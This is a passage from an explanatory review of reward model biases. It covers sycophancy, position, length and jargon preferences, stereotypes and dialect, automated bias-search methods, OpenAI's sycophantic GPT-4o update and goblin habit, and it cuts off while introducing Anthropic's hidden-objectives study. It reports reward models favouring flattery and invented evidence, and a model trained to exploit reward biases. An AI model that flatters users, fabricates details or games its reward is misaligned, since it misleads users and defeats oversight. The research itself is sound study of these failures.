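How often the reward models favored answers that agreed with a mistaken user depended heavily on the subject. The Skywork Llama model did so on 51% of math questions but only 12% of trivia-style ones. Some of this may be a preference for answers that repeat words from the prompt, rather than for agreement itself.

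When the user suggested the right answer instead, the four newer models agreed 84% to 99.6% of the time, so they still distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right suggestions (60%) and wrong ones (63%).

### The order of options and familiar styles

A reward model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can depend on where the right answer appears among the options. Fein and colleagues placed the right answer in each of four positions and found that the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. They summarize the effect as 2 to 28%.

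In a second version, the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa was up to 37 points more accurate when the right option came last. The newer models tended to favor the first option. For the Skywork Llama model, the accuracy gap between having the right option first and having it last was 24 points on math questions but zero on a mixture of reasoning tasks, so a single figure for its position bias would be misleading.

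The last test asked whether rewards depend on how much an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. For a language model m, a prompt x and an answer y, the measure starts with

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y),

which is high when m would have been likely to write y. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Some text is likely under every model, so Fein and colleagues subtract the median score of nine other models:

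Δs_m = s_m − median of the others' scores.

A high value means the answer is more typical of m than of the rest. This value was calculated for ten models and 4,800 answers, then correlated with the rewards.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork models gave lower scores to answers typical of the older Llama 2 models.

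This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because the measure does not hold quality constant, and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better than text typical of Llama 2. The correlations also pool answers to 2,400 prompts, and rewards are not strictly comparable across prompts. Still, a developer who trains a Qwen policy against one of these reward models should not assume that all of the policy's reward reflects quality.

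### How do reward models compare with people?

Fein and colleagues judged answers by correctness, which doesn't help in assessing traits such as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human votes instead. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They took questions from LMArena to test length, structure and jargon, and wrote or generated questions containing an opinion to test sycophancy. To test vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them.

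GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. Crowd workers judged four of the traits. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness questions, which required expertise, so their expectations could more easily have influenced that result.

| Trait | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
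| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below the human rate | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%.

People also prefer structure, so the preference hardly counts as a bias on these questions. The low miscalibration is less impressive than it looks, though, because two judges who each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

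Jargon shows the reverse pattern. The reward models picked the version with jargon in slightly less than half of pairs, while people picked it in only a fifth. If the models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models had apparently learned nothing about when people prefer jargon.

The human votes are noisy. Among pairs with a clear majority, the published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about 16% for length and about 22% for sycophancy. Some of the miscalibration on these traits therefore comes from disagreement among people.

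Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges choosing between two answers. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also strongly preferred sycophantic answers. Developers often use such models to label preference data, so this preference could end up in reward models even if human raters do not share it.

### Did the training data contain these preferences?

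Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Skew counts only which answer gets the higher reward, not by how much, so a skew of 89.5% doesn't show that the reward models exaggerated the 65.5% preference for structure in the data. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this difference would favor the structured version in every pair that differed only in structure, giving a skew of 100%.

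The researchers also measured how the five traits correlated with choices on their rewritten pairs. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so on average people slightly tended to reject responses with more of these traits, while reward models tended to choose them. Part of the difference in size could arise because a reward model chooses consistently while people's choices vary, but this can't explain the difference in sign.

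Neither study measures how many points of reward a trait is worth relative to β, so a skew of 90% could come from a large bonus or a small one. A common scale would be hard to find because reward models spread their scores differently. On RewardBench 2, the average reward difference between good and bad answers is 10.7 points for the Skywork Qwen 8B model and 2.8 for AllenAI's.

### Why do the studies disagree about length?

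Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor longer answers more often than people do, while Fein and colleagues found that the newest models penalize longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested the Skywork V2 models, which came out after those in the earlier study and whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

The tests also differ in what extra length can add. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a longer and a shorter version of the same answer to an everyday question, where extra words can add useful information. In the math test, the solution was already complete at 171 words, so the extra 300 could add little. A reward model that rewards useful information and penalizes padding could favor the longer answer in the first test and the shorter one in the second.

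Other measurements by Fein and colleagues support this explanation. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, all five models, including the four that penalized long math solutions, tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The correlations between length and reward were 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures mix different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. Among 64 answers to the same general-purpose prompt, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for AllenAI's. Among answers to the same math problem, the correlations for all four models were within 0.03 of zero.

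Length bias in the newer models depends on which answers are compared. The models penalize deliberate padding of a finished math solution, but show at most a weak preference for length among ordinary answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward in the reward models they trained in 2023. The datasets differ, but a decline this large probably reflects real progress.

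### Stereotypes and dialects

*Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models for social biases. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the rest were chat models whose training implies a reward. One test, StereoSet, pairs a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" with two possible continuations. One follows a stereotype ("He came here illegally") and the other contradicts it ("He is a legal citizen").

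An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters chose the stereotype in about 51% of pairs overall, because opposite biases in different categories nearly cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in about 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. In the wider group of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes, 12 favored occupational ones, and none significantly favored the opposite of either. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven opposed it.

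A reward model can also avoid stereotypes so strongly that it prefers irrelevant text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired stereotypes with irrelevant sentences such as "The knee was bruised". Of the five models they studied most closely, four preferred the stereotype in 87–95% of pairs, while InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56%. However, when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B behaved like the other four.

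Two tests of gender bias can disagree about the same model. WinoGender uses sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as one in which a technician tells a customer that "he", "she" or "they" could pay with cash. The Skywork model favored "he" over "she" in about 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B favored "she" in about 65%. ArmoRM-8B had no clear preference, yet it favored gender stereotypes on StereoSet more strongly than any of the other four models. Small changes to the test can also change these pronoun preferences. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence reduced the Skywork model's preference for "he" to about 61%. Scoring the same sentences in batches of a different size changed 2–20% of the choices, because some reward differences were as small as rounding errors.

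*Reward Model Perspectives* also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take on the views of a particular group was not enough to correct their biases.

Evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences between texts in African American Language, and they often gave those texts lower scores. They also favored replies in White Mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. A policy trained on such rewards could learn to answer these users in White Mainstream English.

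In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning questions written in both standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant difference in average reward between the dialects, but its direction depended on the task. Rewards were higher for standard English on questions about algorithms and for African American English on questions about logic and planning. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

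In this test the question was in the dialect, so the difference may only shift all scores for a question by the same amount, which has no effect on training. Mire and colleagues found lower scores for texts written in the dialect, which is more worrying because training can steer a policy away from writing such texts.

Elle also scored single tokens outside any conversation. Tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard English, so a penalty for a dialect in full texts does not necessarily come from low scores for its individual words.

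### Does a high benchmark score mean less bias?

Developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Most cases contain one good answer and three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, and that scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

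Among the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, those with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to be less sycophantic, but not always. AllenAI's model scored ten points higher than the smallest Skywork model but sided with mistaken users more often. Higher scores did not go with smaller penalties for hedging. The Skywork Llama model led the leaderboard at the time but had the second-largest hedging penalty of the five.

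Ghazaryan and Dönmez had a larger sample, 24 models, but used scores from the first RewardBench. Higher-scoring models were much better at recognizing safe and ethical answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They were also more likely to avoid racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, so higher-scoring models tended to be slightly worse at avoiding them, although this could be chance.

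Even the results for race and religion may be weak evidence that benchmark scores predict stereotype avoidance. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared reward models only with others built on the same family of language models, both correlations fell to about zero. The underlying language model predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining.

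A benchmark can miss a bias because its good and bad answers usually differ in many ways at once, so a bonus for confident wording changes the result only if it outweighs all the other differences. When Fein and colleagues removed one direction from the reward models' internal activity, the average hedging penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used extra training pairs to halve the average gap between their reward models' skew and people's, and scores on the first RewardBench barely changed.

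## How can unknown biases be found before training?

Most tests of reward models start from a trait that someone already suspects, such as length or hedging. Wang and colleagues built an automatic search for biases that nobody has named in advance. The search needs only the scores that a reward model gives to answers, so developers can run it before training a policy, even if they can't inspect the reward model's internals.

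### A search by variation and selection

The search runs separately on each of 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, one language model invents situations and another writes the prompts a user might send in them. The search then goes through these steps:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, write answers to the prompts, and the reward model scores them.
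2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that seem to go with high rewards. After merging similar proposals, the search has 64 candidates.
3. GPT-5-mini rewrites answers to add each candidate attribute. The average change in reward is the bias strength, R(A).
4. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with those that lower the reward most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges rewrites against originals for the rest, which gives the judge's win rate, J(A). The search drops up to 30% of the candidates here, starting with those the judge likes most.
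5. Of the remaining candidates, the search keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier.
6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 3 with the survivors and their variations.

In step 2, the instructions don't mention reward models or bias, because mentioning them might lead the language model to list biases it has read about. They also reverse the scores, so the answers with the highest rewards appear to have the lowest. The language model has to find what the apparently bad answers have in common, which should draw its attention to faults.

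Step 5 uses a Pareto frontier to select candidates for both high bias strength and a low judge win rate. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. For example, extra spacing between words had a bias strength of 0.91 and a win rate of 0.22, while triple spacing had 0.41 and 0.03. Neither rules out the other, because extra spacing has the stronger bias but also the higher win rate. A candidate with 0.30 and 0.10 would be off the frontier, because triple spacing is better on both measures. The search takes every candidate on the frontier first, then the frontier of those that remain, and so on until it has enough.

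After five rounds, the search has tried about 320 attributes on a topic and keeps ten. With so many tried, some will look like biases by luck, so the ten go through a new test on prompts the search has not used. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) now do the rewriting. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes in the test, so with ten attributes a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.10, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

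Usually, zero to five attributes per topic passed. Wang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and attributes that people would not mind. They tested the rest on a third set of prompts, with a threshold of 0.01. To pass, an attribute had to show the effect with at least two of the three rewriters.

### Results on a leading reward model

On Skywork-V2-8B, the search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, 10 of the candidates significantly raised the reward, but the judge significantly disfavored them. The table gives the range of results across the three rewriters.

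| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Explains technical terms in parentheses | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
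| Puts triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Says that the user's vigilance shows responsible skepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
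| Adds a checklist for reporting the behavior | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The wide ranges in some rows show how much the result depends on which model does the rewriting. For example, long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, one of the seven candidates that failed, raised the reward by 6.37 points with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. GPT-5-mini's rewrites gave the largest increase for 12 of the 17 candidates, about twice as many as expected by chance. The search used only GPT-5-mini until validation, so it probably selected some candidates partly because of side effects of that model's rewrites.

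Another candidate that failed was ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" The phrase reliably raised the reward by about 0.9 points, but answers with it had a win rate of exactly 0.50 with the judge, so the reward model's preference is pointless but doesn't count as a bias.

### From a typo to triple spaces

One of the sampled answers on political opinions happened to contain a typo, and three rounds of variation led the search from that typo to triple spacing.

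| Step | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces separating the words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spacing | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes with positive bias strengths would have ended this line of exploration immediately. They probably survived because their win rates with the judge were so low. Repeated words had a win rate of 0.00, the lowest possible, so only a candidate with the same win rate and a higher bias strength could have kept them off the frontier.

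When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, it raised the reward by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 points for workplace emails. It also lowered the reward for code, math and explanations of science. The average change over the 20 topics is about 0.07 points, so a search on a general mixture of prompts would probably have missed this bias.

The reward model's preference for lists on how-to questions depends on the topic in the same way. Wang and colleagues found it while checking their measurements on seven known format preferences. On varied prompts, the reward model favored only bold text, which roughly matches Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' findings for another reward model.

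### Invented evidence

The first row of the table probably shows the most worrying result. Its prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a hotfix that secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC players play *Elden Ring* together. The original answer said this couldn't be verified. The rewriting model made up a quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes," and added it to the answer.

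Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model rewarded invented details in general, not just quotations, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand: specific but subtly false details about the event. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused or complied. The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, about twice as much as the quotations, and the judge's win rate was 0.156. Wen and colleagues (2024) had found that RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models with this bias are one reason.

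The search had therefore found a real bias but described only part of it. If a developer had trained the reward model to penalize only unsourced quotations, the model might have kept rewarding invented dates and names. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the attributes and the pairs of answers by hand at the end of the search.

### What could the search miss?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the search overlooks biases by planting biases toward three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model in both roles, adding a fixed bonus for the planted attribute when it acted as the reward model and subtracting the same amount when it acted as the judge. Random noise represented everything else that affects a score. They then checked whether step 2 proposed the planted attribute.

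The language model often proposed the attribute that had been given a bonus, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't only propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may simply list traits it notices, which does little harm because the later steps measure them. But this makes the test weaker evidence that the method can find unfamiliar biases, since openers, headers and lists are easy to notice. The test also covered only the proposal step, with ten attempts per setting.

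How often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. The language model proposed it most reliably when many answers had it and many did not. If no answer has an attribute, the model has no example of it to work from, though variation can partly make up for this. For example, none of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, and the search found them only because one answer contained a typo. With a different sample, it might not have found them.

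Wang and colleagues also tested whether several rounds of variation work better than one large batch of proposals. They compared five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round with no further selection and variation. Each version tried 320 attributes per topic. To compare the results, they added up the bias strengths of the attributes found, giving less weight to any attribute whose description resembled that of a stronger one:

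score = Σ R(A_i) · (1 − similarity to the most similar stronger attribute).

The version with five rounds did best and the one with a single round did worst, but each version was run only once, and only six topics produced any results. The longer searches also retest the surviving candidates on new prompts in every round, so candidates that scored well by chance are less likely to reach validation. Part of the longer searches' advantage may come from this retesting rather than from the variations.

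### What if the judge has the same bias?

One objection is that the judge is a language model with its own biases. Language model judges have favored sycophantic answers much more often than people do. Wang and colleagues reply that any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge should work, and they publish randomly chosen pairs so that readers can check that the rewritten answers are worse.

This is a fair reply about false alarms, because a person can reject any attribute on the final list. But biases that the judge shares with the reward model never reach the list. The judge did mark down one kind of flattery, telling conspiracy believers that their vigilance shows responsible skepticism, so it does not miss all sycophancy. Repeating the search with judges from other companies, or having people rate a sample of the rejected candidates, would show how much the original judge misses.

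One obstacle is cost, mainly from calls to the judge, which led Wang and colleagues to limit their experiments to the Skywork V2 family. They expect costs to keep falling and hope such audits will become routine. The method can also compare any two models, since it only looks for attributes that one favors and the other doesn't.

### Training a model to explain rewards

RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, is a language model that reads a single pair of answers and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher. It first learns to imitate example explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several reasons for each new pair, and other models test each reason by adding and removing the trait it names. A further round of training uses the reasons that pass both tests as preferred examples and an equal number of the remaining reasons as rejected examples.

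For a reward model called FsfairX, this training raised the share of reasons that passed both tests from 32% to 48% when the explainer was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o reached 36%. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share after training was between 38% and 48%, so most explanations still failed at least one test. The approach needs many rewrites and a separate training run for each reward model, but the trained explainer can explain a new pair in one step.

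To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtered the explanations by testing them, and grouped the rest. They ended up with six suspicious preferences:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning applications nobody asked about
- assertive wording
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

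In their example of the last, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" gains a remark that the speaker is roughly 80–90% confident.

These preferences are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but there is less evidence for them than for the attributes Wang and colleagues found. This is because He and colleagues don't report each preference's average effect on new prompts, and they relied on a language model to decide which preferences had little to do with quality. Whether a preference about statements of uncertainty is a bias depends on the answer, because such statements are useful when they are well founded.

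One indirect check is to train a reward model against the six preferences and see whether it becomes more robust. He et al. added the preferred traits to losing answers and fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on the resulting pairs. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on having found the biases. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs raised the score by 5.5 points and ordinary data raised it by 1.1. For a newer Skywork model with its own explainer, the targeted pairs beat ordinary data by less than half a point on both tests.

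### Searching the preference data

Developers can also look for possible biases before they have a reward model, by checking which traits are associated with preferred answers in the preference data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this with patterns that a computer can check exactly. GPT-4o reads examples without the correct labels and writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false, such as whether a text has more than a certain number of list items. A second language model checks that the code matches its description. The program then tests each pattern's association with the labels on one part of the data and keeps the pattern only if the association holds on another part.

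Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method for text classifiers and then applied it to RewardBench 2. In the safety category, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of an answer being preferred were 161 times as high with such a refusal as without it. In the focus category, long and heavily formatted answers tended to be rejected. Preferred answers in the math category often opened in the style of a teacher, and markdown headers were associated with which answers were preferred in the factuality category. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with preference.

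Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward model biases, but they didn't test any reward model. The patterns are properties of the benchmark's labels, and some are probably features of good answers. If a user asks for help with a crime, for example, a refusal should usually win.

Their own work on classifiers shows why the missing test matters. In a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they found ten patterns associated with the labels and edited examples to remove them. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no significant effect on either, but it was rare and they had only 27 edited examples to test it on. For film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they tested affected the classifier.

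The method is cheap, at $9.54 for a full run on the sentence task. Most of that went to the edits, and about $2.40 went to finding the patterns. Its weakness is that many biases can't be written as a line of code. A program could easily check for triple spacing, if it occurred in the data, but it can't tell an invented quotation from a real one by its form.

### Looking inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find patterns in preference data, can also break a reward model's internal activity into separate features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model. They trained it on the activity in the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it read the last token, usually a punctuation mark, of each sentence in a general collection of text. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this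 gave about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. They then discarded the later layers and computed the reward directly from the features:

reward = Σ z_i · w_i,

where z_i is how active feature i is and w_i is a weight learned from preference data. Every reward is therefore a sum of contributions from particular features, and changing one weight changes the reward only for answers in which that feature is active. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a feature linked to safety, rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose, and rewards for other answers hardly changed. This design didn't reduce overall quality. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model of similar origin.

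It is hard to know what a feature means. GPT-4o named each one after reading texts that activate it. It named one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but one of the three published examples for that feature is a stock closing line with no ethical content, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature often activates on such lines, the reward model may be rewarding a habit much like "Hope this helps!", and readers could not tell this from the feature's name. Checking this would require adding the line to ordinary answers and measuring the change in reward.

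Zhang and colleagues also had to build a new reward model, so their features explain that model's scores and not those of the models developers already use. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model and looks for features related to safety by comparing preferred and rejected answers.

Finding unwanted features without knowing what to look for has proved harder. In an early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) thought their method was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset because it had missed some features that affected the reward. They considered it more useful for explaining why one answer scored higher than another. Wang and colleagues also searched for undesirable features that raise the reward, but found this less fruitful than having a language model propose attributes. They still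 think it deserves further study. An autoencoder could in principle reveal a preference that no language model would propose, but only if some text in the sample activates the feature and someone recognizes what it represents.

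## What have models learned from biased rewards?

OpenAI has blamed its training rewards for two unwanted changes in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the chatbot became much more flattering, and a few months later it began to mention goblins. Users could see both changes, but outsiders know about the training only from OpenAI.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

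OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals that score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

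These users were rating answers to their own prompts, so the GPT-4o case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such ratings make reward models more sycophantic. However, OpenAI reported no comparison with other kinds of ratings.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose the main reward deducts 0.1 points for agreeing with a mistaken user, and each of three changes adds 0.07 points for it. If the reference policy agrees in 20% of its answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 agrees in 8% without the changes and in 16% with any one of them. With all three, agreeing earns a net 0.11 points, and the best policy agrees in 43% of its answers.

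OpenAI also tested the combined update before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

The trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and by which of two answers users prefer, which is much the same kind of approval the new reward used. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did in their ratings.

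Wen and colleagues' finding that models became more convincing but no more accurate suggests that training on approval can also make errors harder for raters to notice. A rater who misses an error gives the wrong answer the same credit as a right one, so training can favor whatever hides errors. A trial with users might not reveal the problem, since they could overlook the same errors.

The April update almost certainly caused the change in GPT-4o, because the problem appeared with the update and OpenAI got more balanced answers by going back to the earlier version. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, gives the weights of the reward signals, or includes a measurement of how much sycophancy increased. The explanation that the main reward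 had been holding sycophancy back is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

### Goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rise of 175% doesn't require a large bias, because in the formula for the best policy, a bonus equal to β makes a rare trait about 2.7 times as common, a rise of about 170%.

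The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at first. The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that prompted the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

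The setting asked for playful language, so the instructions could explain part of this difference. But mentions of the creatures had become more common from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used its coding agent, Codex, to look at answers the model gave during reinforcement learning, comparing those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

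This comparison measures a reward gap, which may not come from the creatures themselves because the answers could differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Goblins would then be an example of what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. OpenAI could test this by replacing the goblins in some answers with other playful images and scoring the answers again. The reward gap is still the right thing to measure for predicting whether goblins will spread, because of the covariance result.

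Goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, which is more surprising because OpenAI had not applied the reward there. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts where the reward doesn't favor goblins. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its answers to others. During training, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both. For instance, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the setting, they would also roughly double without it, such as from 0.02% to 0.04%.

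This spread makes biases harder to predict. A developer who checked the Nerdy reward only on Nerdy conversations could find the preference for goblins, but would have no reason to expect goblins in answers to other users.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in the fine-tuning data. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and training made such answers more common. Developers then used some of the model's own answers to fine-tune it, which made it even more likely to mention goblins. If raters compare answers from such a model, the habit can also enter the preference data.

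A habit can outlast the reward that produced it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A further search found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy setting. For Codex, the company added an instruction to the model's prompt not to mention the creatures.

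OpenAI has more evidence for the cause here than in the GPT-4o case, because it compared rewards for answers to the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. It did not report training the same model without the reward, which would be the most direct test, and it gave no figures for the effect of removing the reward or filtering the data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but they would have fallen whatever the original cause, because two thirds of them were in answers with that setting. The examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are consistent with the proposed loop but don't show how much they contributed.

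Outsiders can confirm the behavior but not the training history. Users independently noticed the references to creatures, and the instruction against mentioning goblins was in a file that Codex stored on users' computers. The figures of 66.7% and 76.2% come only from OpenAI.

### Learning to exploit biases in general

A model that has learned to mention goblins has acquired a particular trait. If the reward changed to favor pigeons, the model would keep mentioning goblins until further training changed the habit. A model could also learn, more generally, to do whatever it expects the reward model to score highly. Such a model would switch to pigeons as soon as it learned about the new preference, without further training.

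In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that they had built a model of this second kind. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 biases that reward models could have. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. Another was a preference for Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid. A third was a penalty for recommending that a user see a doctor.

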